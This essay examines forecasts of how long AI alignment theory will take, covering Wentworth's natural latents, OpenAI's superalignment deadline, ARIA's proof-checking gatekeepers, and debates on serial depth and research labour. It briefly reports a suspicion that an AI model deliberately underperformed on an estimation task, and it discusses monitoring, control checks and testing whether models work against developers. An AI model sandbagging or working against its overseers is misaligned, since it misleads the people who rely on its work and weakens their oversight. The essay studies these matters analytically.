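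Theory had gone faster than Wentworth expected and practice slower. He pointed out that this pattern can be a warning that a theory is becoming disconnected from reality, but he thought the difference was still too small to worry about. He ended the year slightly more optimistic, mainly because other researchers seemed to be converging on the same problem. In 2021 he had predicted that within about five years alignment researchers would have a general roadmap and set of tools. He now gave a 40% chance that within one or two years they would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

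By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would come together soon, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. If the 40% forecast did not come true, its Brier score is 0.16, which is respectable, but whether it came true depends on what "mainly" means.

His private estimate for the theory did worse. The three years he had estimated for the core concepts ran out in late 2024. A year later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he wrote that natural latents were arguably the only rigorous foothold anyone had on the central problem, and that he and Lorell did not know what the next one would look like. The theory describes which information a concept should carry but not how best to represent it. For example, it can suggest that temperature and pressure belong in a law about gases, but it is little help in finding the law. He and Lorell understand even less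 about how neural networks come to represent patterns in the world.

Wentworth is therefore still looking for definitions, which has already taken longer than the three years he allowed. His original odds can't be scored yet because the period they covered runs into the 2030s.

### The attempt to build a product

Wentworth wanted to learn from customers whether the theory worked. *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a dialogue that grew out of his grant application, mentions that he might release products to test his hypotheses. He and Lorell chose an image editor that would find natural latents inside an existing image generator and let users change them. If natural latents match human concepts, each edit should change something in the picture that a person would recognise.

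They spent three to four months on it in late 2023 and early 2024, deliberately trying the quickest and crudest method at every step. It did not work very well. They had expected to learn something even from a failure, but they learned very little, and Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". He told a reader that the results were about as good as those from his earlier test on handwritten digits. In that test, moving anything in a natural way was enough, but this time they had wanted to move one person's head. They also spent several weeks applying the theory to fluids, hoping for a much better simulator, and got nothing notable.

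A rushed experiment is weak evidence against a theory, since the shortcuts may have caused the failure. But Wentworth had said in 2021 that if a theory does not work in practice, its inventors are still confused. By that standard, he and Lorell had not yet shown that natural latents had resolved the confusion.

### Three to four times too slow

In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell estimated they would need to become three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. Wentworth thought working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, so he considered another gain of that size plausible but not easy. He hoped regular feedback from experiments would provide it.

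He thought the excitement about OpenAI's new reasoning models, o1 and o3, was probably overblown, in which case self-improving AI was about ten years away. If the excitement was justified, he expected it in two to three years. Taken literally, needing to work three to four times faster to finish in ten years means that the job would take 30 to 40 years at the existing pace. Two years earlier, he had expected to need about seven more years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because by 2024 he expected to do more of the work without help from the rest of the field. Even so, his estimate rose substantially while he was producing new theorems.

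Wentworth also predicted that if the excitement was overblown, another AI winter (a collapse in interest and funding) was likely within a year or so. None came, and by late 2026 AI systems were proving old conjectures. This is some evidence for his shorter range, which ends between late 2026 and late 2027.

In 2021, and again in 2023, Wentworth said he would change strategy only when 18 to 24 months remained, about the time he thought he would need to build something from whatever theory existed. On the shorter range, that point came by the middle of 2026 at the latest. In the 2025 post he still planned to concentrate on foundations until very late, because people who don't understand alignment well can't tell whether an AI's work on it is any good. He did not say how much time he thought was left, and a reader asked in the comments how his view had changed.

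### Whether the theory became general too early

Another commenter on the 2025 post accused Wentworth and Lorell of a mistake that Francis Bacon had described four centuries earlier, jumping from a few examples to the most general principles. Bacon recommended generalizing gradually, through intermediate principles. The commenter thought that natural latents lumped together things that should be treated separately, such as a particular tree and the category "tree", a distinction that linguists teach to beginners. He suggested studying individual words in detail and then groups of similar words, and he suspected that the existing theory was too simple to be useful.

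A second critic agreed. He doubted that there could be a single formula for good concepts, just as there isn't one for useful technologies. He guessed that at least 10,000 people had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell had. The first commenter thought this figure was much too high and ranked Wentworth among the best philosophers of alignment.

The 2025 paper contains a partial answer to the charge. Wentworth and Lorell's main motive for developing natural latents was the study of physical systems such as gases, but their case for the two conditions doesn't depend on such examples. They begin with a requirement, guaranteed translation, and prove that only natural latents meet it. Studying more examples may not produce a definition anyway, since researchers on actual causation have collected examples for decades without agreeing on one. But the proof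 doesn't establish that the concepts people care about are natural latents, and on this point the critics have the better case. The first commenter expected concepts such as love and humour to depend on how human minds are built. If he is right, an AI could share our concepts of gases and trees but have no good concept of what we value, and the search for a goal inside it would fail.

Wentworth had also warned in 2023 that anyone looking for a theory of concepts must be especially careful not to impose their own categories. Inexperienced theorists, he wrote, usually impose them by inventing mathematical definitions too quickly. Experiments can reveal such a mistake but not correct it. This makes the image editor's failure more serious, because he and Lorell had counted on the editor to reveal their mistakes.

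The commenters also disagreed about whether someone who had found a good goal could edit an AI to pursue it. The second critic thought it might one day be possible to make a person pursue a chosen mathematical problem for ten minutes, but not to give them a new long-term goal by any small edit. Another participant replied that people can plan for goals they don't hold almost as well as for their own, so the part of a mind that makes plans may be fairly easy to redirect. The critic answered by imagining trying to alter a person on a desert island so that they would spend 50 years on one problem in number theory. Over the years the person would wonder why they were doing it, and removing their ability to ask that question would probably ruin their ability to do mathematics. After a few hours' thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems but still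 considered human values a much harder target, because the edit would have to survive everything the AI later learned and every way it changed.

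## Two programmes with deadlines at OpenAI and Britain's ARIA

Wentworth's dates committed only himself and Lorell. Two much larger organisations have set deadlines for alignment work, both in 2027. OpenAI gave itself until July 2027 to find out how to control AI far more capable than people. ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, plans to finish a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI by the end of that year. OpenAI's effort was mainly experimental, so it is a better test of dated promises about alignment than of forecasts about mathematics.

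### OpenAI's four years

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike that would try to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". The opening lines of the announcement set a bolder goal, to solve the whole problem of steering such systems in that time. According to a footnote, OpenAI would also have to convince researchers in machine learning and AI safety that it had succeeded. Few alignment goals let outsiders judge success, though OpenAI did not name any judges.

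OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years. *AISN 14*, a 2023 issue of an AI safety newsletter, called this the largest single commitment to alignment by any leading AI company or government. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold by 2027, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

Companies train their models by having people rate the answers, then making highly rated answers more common. OpenAI expected this method to fail once a model's work became too difficult for people to judge, so it proposed to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a person and run it on a huge amount of computing power. That AI would help align a somewhat more capable system, which would help align the next.

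People would have to trust the first of these systems before anyone had solved the problem it was working on. OpenAI planned to have other AIs help people check the system's work, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious structures inside the network. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement why the work should take four years. It thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030, so it probably based the deadline more on when it might need an answer than on how long the work would take.

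The team's best-known result came in December 2023. Collin Burns and colleagues asked what happens when a weak supervisor trains a stronger student, as people would have to do with a superintelligence. They had a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, label a set of questions, and they trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the student recovered:

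(student's score − supervisor's score) / (score of GPT-4 trained on correct answers − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60% and GPT-4 trained on correct answers scores 90%, a student that scores 84% has recovered 80% of the gap. Burns and colleagues recovered nearly 80% on standard language tasks by also rewarding GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers. Plain training recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. This task is closer to what companies do when they align a model. Burns and colleagues warned that existing methods might work poorly on superhuman models.

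The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%. The Indian Express' *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team* describes two more teams that OpenAI had closed by February 2026. The closure of the mission alignment team matters less than its name suggests, because OpenAI described the team's work as explaining the company's mission to employees and the public.

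In December 2026, seven months before the deadline, OpenAI has not met its own test. In January Leike still called the problem unsolved for the kind of models the goal covered. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes an essay that OpenAI published on 30 November. The essay proposes limits on how far superintelligence may get ahead of people, which developers could relax as they became more confident in their alignment techniques. In 2023 OpenAI hoped to make superintelligent systems follow human intent by 2027. It now says that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding.

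The automated researcher is also behind schedule. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, in autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the alignment deadline. In June 2026 it softened this to AI systems doing "a significant fraction" of its research together with people. An AI could become good at alignment research before it can do every kind of research, but the 2023 plan required such an AI well before July 2027 so that it would have time to do the work.

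Outside researchers have only just begun to check OpenAI's claims about alignment from inside the company. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing, among other things, whether training gave OpenAI's models any incentive to work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that they provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Apollo will test OpenAI's existing models, so even a favourable report would not show that the company can align a superintelligence.

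### A model, a specification and a proof

ARIA's programme is called Safeguarded AI, and David Dalrymple was its first director. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposes a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI act only after a machine has checked a proof that the risk is below an agreed limit. A gatekeeper needs a mathematical model of the part of the world the AI will affect, such as an electricity grid. It also needs a specification, an exact statement of what has to happen in that model. One of Dalrymple's examples can be put in words as

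P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

where both halves assume the same weather, the same breakdowns and the same luck. An AI that does nothing always passes, so a second specification has to require it to do its job. If an AI saves ten people from a blackout but its actions kill an eleventh, it has broken the rule on that occasion, because rescues don't offset harm. People may well want a different rule, and Dalrymple planned for the groups affected to negotiate over it.

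The third part is a certificate, a proof in a form that a simple program can check. Suppose an AI controls a machine whose temperature rises by one degree each minute with probability 1/3 and falls by one degree with probability 2/3. In this toy model it can fall as far as it likes, but the machine explodes if it ever gets 14 degrees above its starting point. Let T be the number of degrees above the start, and give each temperature the score 2^T. The average score one minute later is

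(1/3) × 2^(T+1) + (2/3) × 2^(T−1) = 2^T

so on average the score never changes. It starts at 1 and can't be negative, so the chance that it ever reaches 2^14, or 16,384, is at most 1 in 16,384. The machine therefore meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, however long it runs.

The right score takes some ingenuity to find but only one line of arithmetic to check. Dalrymple wanted to use this difference to let a powerful AI that nobody trusts search for the certificate, since people would have to trust only the checker and the model.

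### Whether anyone can model the world

The proof about the machine depends on the model's figure of 1/3. If the temperature really rises 40% of the time, the risk of an explosion is 1 in 292, and the proof, though still correct, is about a different machine.

Andrew Dickson made this objection on LessWrong in August 2024. He argued that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers people fear most from AI involve things far too complicated to model, such as what a new biological agent would do to a human body. He did not expect better AI to change this soon. An older objection comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, who wrote in 2019 that the world is endlessly complex and that researchers should stop trying to build their own picture of it into machines.

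Dalrymple quotes Sutton and agrees with him. He wanted a language in which AI systems could write models, with human experts auditing each one, rather than having ARIA write down what the world contains. He also wanted the language to let a modeller who doesn't know a probability give a range. If the modeller knows only that the machine's temperature rises at most 40% of the time, the score 1.5^T never increases on average, whatever the true figure. The certificate then guarantees a risk below 1 in 10,000 only if the machine can tolerate 23 degrees of heating instead of 14. If the temperature might rise half the time, no safety margin is wide enough for that guarantee.

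Another reply is that the gatekeeper can keep comparing incoming measurements with the model and hand control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. This helps only if the backup is safe in whatever situation the model failed to predict.

These replies are good enough for an electricity grid, but they don't answer Dickson's point about biology, and Dalrymple concedes much of it in his rules for choosing applications. He wanted subjects that scientists already understand in principle and that small disturbances don't make unpredictable. He also excluded media and advertising, where reliability matters less. Defining "harm" for a grid operator is far easier than defining what is good for people, so the programme could succeed completely without formalising Friendly AI.

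### How ARIA's programme changed

Dalrymple planned to finish by demonstrating an AI behind a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field. The AI would outperform existing methods there, and its full use would be worth billions of pounds. Mathematicians and programmers would first build the language and the checker. A single organisation would then adapt leading AI systems to write models and find proofs, and ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered it £18 million. Other teams would work on applications. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £5.4 million for them in the first phase and £8.4 million about a year later.

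In a simple model of rival AI developers, he also found that they might all agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers if this made the world safe enough within 15 years and earned them more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could. The 15 years is a condition for agreement, not a forecast, and he gave no probability that it would be enough.

The first changes were small. In 2024 Dalrymple moved early work with possible users from last to second in the schedule, so their needs could shape the tools. A revision of his thesis, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, put more research under the strand that builds the tools, opened it to several academic groups and added plans for international cooperation.

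In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the £18 million grant when the selection was already under way. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop, and that he would probably have chosen no winner. ARIA put the money into the tools instead.

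ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes the changes that followed in the first half of 2026. The agency dropped the second phase of applications in physical systems, though it let existing projects run to their planned end. It had hoped to show that putting AI behind gatekeepers was much safer than offering it to everyone as a chatbot. That made sense only if companies might hold back their most dangerous models, and ARIA concluded they would not. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him.

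In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis from May 2026, Ammann writes that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She dates the programme from mid-2024 to the end of 2027 and redirects it towards helping society withstand attacks, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA offered £20 million, about a third of the programme's budget, for software with machine-checked proofs of its security. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes three to six teams receiving roughly £3 million each. The first call closed on 1 July, and ARIA then began accepting applications continuously. By November it had moved the programme into a different research area, and ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* called Ammann the programme's former director.

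The new scope avoids most of the difficulty that Dickson described. Engineers design processors to follow exact rules, so a model of a running program is much easier to get right than a model of a city. Programmers in an American military project called HACMS have already used software with proofs of correctness in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and Ammann reports that it withstood sustained attack by testers. A proof still covers only the attacks in its model, as Rabin found with his cipher. ARIA now has a better chance of a useful result by the end of 2027, but we would learn little from it about whether anyone can model the rest of the world well enough.

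Dalrymple's own expectations also changed. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him in January 2026 as saying that the science needed to rely on advanced AI was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. That month, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

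### The plan of 2024, two years later

*Have we already lost?*, a series of LessWrong posts from April 2026, described what its author had understood to be the AI safety community's plan in mid-2024. Companies would promise in advance to pause if their models became too dangerous, which would give researchers time to get AI systems to do alignment research. The researchers would then turn the results into technical solutions and policies. This last step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it. The plan was close to OpenAI's 2023 plan, but without the deadline.

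A commenter replied that this was the plan of people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that others in the field had deliberately kept pursuing different plans. MIRI, for example, had already turned to seeking an international halt.

The plan made two assumptions relevant to how long a theory might take. The first was that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without AI's help. The second was that people could state the technical problems exactly enough for AI systems to work on them, even if those systems were good only at tasks with easily checked answers. The second assumption is a forecast about formalisation, and by Muehlhauser's account it covers the part that people are worst at.

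The second post, also titled *Have we already lost?*, lists what went badly. The companies' promises turned out weaker than their proponents had hoped, and even Anthropic loosened its own. AI advanced fast enough that nobody could rule out nearly complete automation of programming by 2028. The more ambitious research had mostly not produced major results. This included attempts to work out what the parts of a neural network do, and several mathematical programmes such as singular learning theory, which studies how networks learn.

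Improvised methods did better. In April, the third *Have we already lost?* post reported that they had kept working on more capable models than some people expected, and that models' written reasoning was still fairly honest and useful for monitoring them. These findings may already be out of date, because in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

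The posts are one person's recollections, which the author says were written very quickly. They give no probabilities from 2024, so nobody can score the author's forecasts, and people tend to remember their old expectations as closer to what happened than they were. The part about company promises is more believable, because the author helped write the original proposal for such promises and admits to having been naive about them.

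### Money and focus

OpenAI's deadline attracted resources for a while. The company promised computing power and, in December 2023, announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers. The date also gave one team a clear target for ten months. But OpenAI had made the promise to itself, so when it dissolved the team, nobody could hold it to the date or to the 20% of computing power it had promised.

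At ARIA the money belonged to the programme, so when the plan failed the agency still had the £18 million and about two years to spend it. Dalrymple said he wanted results sooner because he expected AI to change society sooner, and that software gives faster feedback than physical systems. The limited time focused the work, partly by pushing it away from the hardest question. People worked hard on every part of the 2024 plan without a deadline, so fear of how fast AI is advancing may focus work about as well as a deadline does.

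Neither deadline was a forecast of when a theory of alignment would be finished, but ARIA set its mathematicians one checkable task. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, they are to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. By September 2026 some of their projects had closed, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy, and others were still running. If the definition appears by the end of 2027, it will have taken about three and a half years. People who have decided what they mean by "harm" could then use it to write that meaning down exactly.

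## Whether more researchers can shorten the wait

ARIA divided the job of defining its languages among several academic groups. That saves time if the groups can work on different parts at once, but not if each part has to wait for the one before. A problem's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of research steps that must be done in order. Some people estimate the wait for alignment from serial depth, and others from the total amount of labour. These methods lead to different conclusions about hiring, because more researchers can finish the labour sooner but do little to shorten the chain.

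### Friendly AI and the economy

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, asked whether economic growth is good for a world that is about to build AI. He thought growth was a large part of human welfare in a world with no AI ahead of it, but he expected the future to depend on whether people worked out Friendly AI before somebody built a dangerous one. If they failed, he thought the most likely reason would be that Friendly AI needs a theory of how an AI can rewrite itself and keep its goals, and that many steps of this theory have to be worked out one after another. Dangerous AI could come from many teams trying things at once and combining whatever worked, and it would gain more from faster computers. A richer world has more teams and faster computers, so he expected growth to speed up dangerous AI more than Friendly AI. He wrote that he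 would prefer a world where dangerous AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035.

He wanted to know whether a good person should turn down chances to speed up the economy. He did not want anyone to try to slow it, which he thought would be risky and ineffective.

Paul Christiano, who had helped MIRI look for a way around Löb's theorem, objected that the argument needed five things to be true at once:

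- The future depends mainly on whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI.
- That AI is coming soon, and relevant work has begun.
- Success depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals.
- The main difficulty of that theory, compared with work on dangerous AI, is its serial depth.
- A 1% rise in economic activity noticeably changes how far people divide AI work among themselves.

Christiano did not see how anyone could give any of these more than a 50% chance, and he put the chance of all five together at less than 1%.

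Yudkowsky replied that listing enough requirements can make anything look improbable, even a past Moon landing. He gave odds of 5 or 10 to 1 in favor of the first claim and called the second irrelevant, since even 80 years would not make him relax. He merged the third and fourth, giving odds of between 2 and 4 to 1 that Friendly AI contains problems that are harder to divide, and gave the last claim at least 10 to 1. Converting these odds to probabilities and multiplying them gives about 51% at the low end (5/6 × 2/3 × 10/11) and 66% at the high end, at least fifty times Christiano's figure.

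Another reader, Chris Hallquist, then spent a few hours looking for evidence that such lists mislead people. Psychologists had found that people rate death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" as more probable than death from natural causes. The wording of a question evidently affects the answer, but this experiment listed alternatives, any one of which would be enough. Hallquist found no experiment that tested quite what Yudkowsky had in mind.

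Christiano's better objection was an analogy to a dam that is safe only if its engineers understand the theory before they build it. Hardly anyone would conclude that adding engineers makes the dam more dangerous because one of them might stumble on a way to build it without the theory. The comparison is good for a single project but weaker for AI, because a dam has one owner who can make the builders wait, whereas AI companies compete.

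Wei Dai, another participant, showed that growth could do harm even if both kinds of research were equally easy to divide. In his hypothetical example, dangerous AI takes 1,000 units of work and receives 10 a year, while Friendly AI takes 2,000 and receives 1 a year. Without growth, dangerous AI arrives after 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. Friendly AI is a twentieth finished in either case, but growth has removed about 65 years in which people might have noticed the problem and moved resources. Yudkowsky added that many of the likely ways for people to notice depended on a social movement growing faster than the economy.

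### Whether the chain is really so long

In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, Katja Grace granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth has the opposite effect from the one he claimed. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several people, each starting out ignorant. Her examples were self-driving cars and better coffee lids, which leave more of the day for research. Her argument is convincing about chores. It would fail if growth did nothing for people's ability to think, but she did not find it obvious that growth has no such benefit.

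The commenter owencb pointed out that the length of a chain of sequential steps isn't fixed. Institutions such as peer review already let people divide work that is naturally sequential, and they have helped mathematicians explore new areas quickly. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a similar point about AI research. Limits on dividing that work could slow or prevent an acceleration, so forecasters also have to estimate how much people would gain by investing in better ways to divide it. If ordinary AI research also has long chains, it differs less from alignment work than Yudkowsky supposed.

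Another commenter, Vaniver, suspected that people are biased towards seeing their own work as sequential and everyone else's as easy to share out. To test for this, he suggested asking whether you would rather have two copies of yourself for six months or one for a year. You would then ask the same question about someone in another field and see whether you could justify a different answer.

Soares, like Yudkowsky, thinks alignment requires a long series of steps that must be done in order, and he illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose that aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided into five-year pieces that people work on side by side. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, none of which can be finished sooner. Now suppose that powerful AI is 26 years away, and that some research would complete the 900 person-years of divisible work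 but bring AI two years closer. Soares would reject the trade because 24 years is too short to finish any of the 25-year pieces.

He expected such long pieces because a field often grows up around slightly wrong concepts. The next generation replaces those concepts, having learned enough of the machinery to understand the problem while still young enough to see it differently. He thought analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics had developed this way. He argued that if alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough no matter how many people join in, and he considered even 25 years optimistic.

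The older cases support him only in part. Gödel could hardly have ruled out a consistency proof before Hilbert's school had worked out what form one might take. Probability theory fits less well. If Fréchet was right that Kolmogorov only put together parts that were already available, more researchers might have assembled the theory sooner.

Soares also claims that skilled alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that quadrupling their number does not get the job done in a quarter of the time, because each able newcomer tends to start a new direction rather than speed up someone else's. Exceptions include the joint work on logical induction and, by Wentworth's own account, his partnership with Lorell.

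Even if Soares is right, pursuing separate directions can shorten the wait. Suppose one research programme has a constant 1% chance of success each year, which gives it a half-life of 69 years. Ten independent programmes of the same kind would together have a half-life of about 7 years, even though none of them helps any other. This works only if the programmes really differ and success can come early. If every programme needs 25 years of sequential steps, running ten of them will still take at least 25 years.

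### Steam engines, Apollo and alignment in person-years

In 2023 Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, marked trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. The curve he drew for Anthropic's view is highest between the steam engine and Apollo, with a smaller peak near impossible. His colleague Evan Hubinger uses the same scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Hubinger thinks it is still very possible that alignment is as hard as Apollo, and says researchers have seen little evidence against this. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could be close.

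The scale has no units, but *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a post by someone who calls himself Roger, tries to supply them by estimating how much labour each mark represents.

| Task | Period | Person-years | What the estimate includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | Safety work only |
| Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | All the rocketry that led to the Moon landings |
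| P versus NP | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 so far | Work on the problem and some nearby theory |
| Alignment | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 so far | Safety and alignment work, and some theory of how networks learn |

Most of these numbers are rough estimates that Roger asked AI models to make. For steam engines, the model estimated 100 to 300 person-years for the early inventors' work on safety, 500 to 1,200 for thermodynamics, and 2,000 to 8,000 for testing materials and writing engineering codes. It estimated 10,000 to 20,000 for boiler inspection, with the explanation that 500 to 1,500 inspectors worked for 45 years. Multiplying those numbers gives 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, so the estimate makes sense only if there were far fewer inspectors for much of the period.

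For alignment, the models started from Stephen McAleese's count of full-time safety researchers and adjusted it to include part-time and academic work. Versions of Claude gave totals between 3,800 and 12,600, while ChatGPT's ranged from 3,500 to 26,000. Roger found no clear reason for the difference and considered whether one of the models was deliberately doing the task badly. He kept the whole range, added as many as 1,200 person-years for learning theory, and took about 10,000 as the middle.

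He then looked at how far the older fields had got with the same amount of work. Steam engine safety had received 10,000 person-years by the 1880s, when engineers had good safety valves and most of thermodynamics, and were close to finished. Rocketry reached 10,000 around 1950, when American engineers had fired most of their captured German V-2 rockets and a Moon landing still looked decades away. Roger judged that alignment was less advanced than steam engine safety had been at that point, but more advanced than rocketry. He guessed that about 10% of the work was done, or perhaps 20% excluding the routine part. If 10% is done, his middle estimate of 10,000 person-years so far implies a total of 100,000. His full ranges give totals from 18,000 to 270,000.

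The comparison is less exact than it looks in the table. Roger counted only safety work for steam engines but all work for rockets, because he found it hard to separate safety from the rest of rocketry, and this puts the two marks much further apart. He calls the 10% a gut feeling. It comes from his own survey of progress in the field and would be the same if the person-years were wrong by a factor of three. The survey also covers any method of making large language models safe, so someone could agree that this work is 20% done and still think that a mathematical theory has barely begun.

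Roger's estimates show that theory may take only a small share of the labour in a large project. Thermodynamics accounts for about 4% of the work on steam engine safety, but it took some sixty years. The pioneers of rocket theory put in perhaps 300 person-years between 1903 and 1945, and some 97% of the labour for Apollo came in the last fifteen years. A forecaster who measured either project by the share of person-years completed would have thought it had barely started when much of the theory was already in place.

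P versus NP is harder to place on the scale. Roger assumed, "very arbitrarily" by his own account, that enough of the problem is solved to put the total between 6,000 and 60,000 person-years. That is about as much as steam engine safety and far less than Apollo, although P versus NP ranks above both. He concludes that beyond Apollo the scale measures how far a problem depends on new ideas that money cannot buy, rather than how much labour it takes.

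He argues that putting alignment in that part of the scale requires believing that most current safety work will be useless for AI far more capable than people, and that success needs some abstract advance that few researchers are working on or could work on. He doubts both claims, and expects alignment to be more like air or nuclear safety, where engineers keep adding precautions and patching holes, than like cryptography. MIRI would choose the comparison with cryptography, because it expects an AI to look for any holes that remain.

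McAleese's figures suggest that the field grows by about 20% a year. Roger calculates that five more years at that rate would take the work from 10% done to 25%, or from 20% to 50%. If growth rose at once to 50% a year, the field would have nearly eight times as many people after five years but only four times as much finished work, because most of the newcomers would have arrived recently. The work would then be 40% or 80% done, depending on the starting point. Extending his calculation puts completion about 13 or 9 years away at the present growth rate, and about 7 or 6 at the faster one. All these estimates assume that no part of the work has to wait for another.

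### The chain or the labour, whichever is longer

The two methods fit into one formula. Let W be the total work in person-years, N the number of researchers, and L the length in years of the longest chain. Then the time T satisfies

T ≥ the larger of L and W/N

because N people can do at most N person-years of work in a year, and nobody can finish before the longest chain does. Take an invented project with 3,000 person-years of work and a 15-year chain. A hundred people need at least 30 years. Two hundred need at least 15, and so do a thousand, although a thousand people could do 3,000 person-years of divisible work in three.

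These are minimum times. Computer scientists who schedule programs on several processors also use a maximum. Suppose that each task needs one person, anyone can do any task, and nobody sits idle while a task is ready. Everyone can be busy for at most W/N years in total, since by then all the work is finished. Whenever someone is idle, others are already doing every task that is ready, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. This can last at most L years in total. The whole project therefore takes at most W/N + L years.

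| Researchers | W/N | Minimum years | Maximum years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| 200 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 15 | 18 |

Going from 200 people to 1,000 leaves the minimum at 15 years but lowers the maximum from 30 to 18. With 200 people, the project takes 15 years only if everyone is busy the whole time, which is unlikely when people often have to wait for someone else's result. Extra people give some protection against bad planning. In practice, newcomers also need training, which the formula ignores.

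Soares and Roger disagree about which of the two quantities is larger. Soares's example has 1,000 person-years of work and a 25-year chain, so adding people beyond 40 doesn't reduce the minimum below 25 years. Roger's figures imply that about 90,000 person-years of work remain and that the field now does about 1,800 a year. At that rate the work would take 50 years, so hiring would help a great deal unless the chain is nearly that long. Yudkowsky said that the chain was long but never estimated its length, so he can't be included in this comparison.

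For a mathematical theory, the relevant N is the number of people able to work on it, which is far below 1,800. In Soares's example, a group of 30, roughly the size MIRI reached, would need at least 33 years, and ten more people would lower the minimum to 25. In the 2013 discussion, the commenter jimrandomh made a similar point about money. He thought sequential steps were more likely to hold back the computer chip industry than Friendly AI research, because the chip industry had so much money that it had probably already done whatever work people could do in parallel.

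More money may not bring in the right people, though. Wei Dai thought there was plenty of technical talent to recruit but much less philosophical talent, and that giving an AI the right goals was mainly a philosophical problem. Yudkowsky said he would consider trusting a clear-sighted government with a secret project of thousands of researchers, modeled on the Manhattan Project. He expected secrecy to let more people share the work without helping anyone build a dangerous AI. But he said the project might still not solve the problem of serial depth, and he thought it was politically impossible.

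### Buying a decade, or a year or two

People who think the chain is long have to ask for more time. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They let AI improve until the mid-2030s, pause its development at about the level of the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment.

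The length of the pause depends on how long the deal can last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the treaties that limited American and Russian missiles held for decades. Someone might use the missing 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous AI in secret, though the project calculates that this would take more than ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so dangerous AI will eventually need too little hardware for inspectors to find. These are reasons to finish the work within a decade or two, but they don't show that a decade is enough. The scenario also leaves less time than the post's summary of about ten years of work after the pause begins, because the pause begins in the mid-2030s and governments start handing control of their most dangerous weapons to aligned AIs around 2040.

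In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only people did the research. He hopes for numerous, fast and honest AIs to do research, and finds it plausible that with their help the work would take a few years. In the best case that Astral Codex Ten describes, these AIs would replace neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove it aligned, or at least willing to accept correction. Plan A thus includes the hope of a formal theory but doesn't require one.

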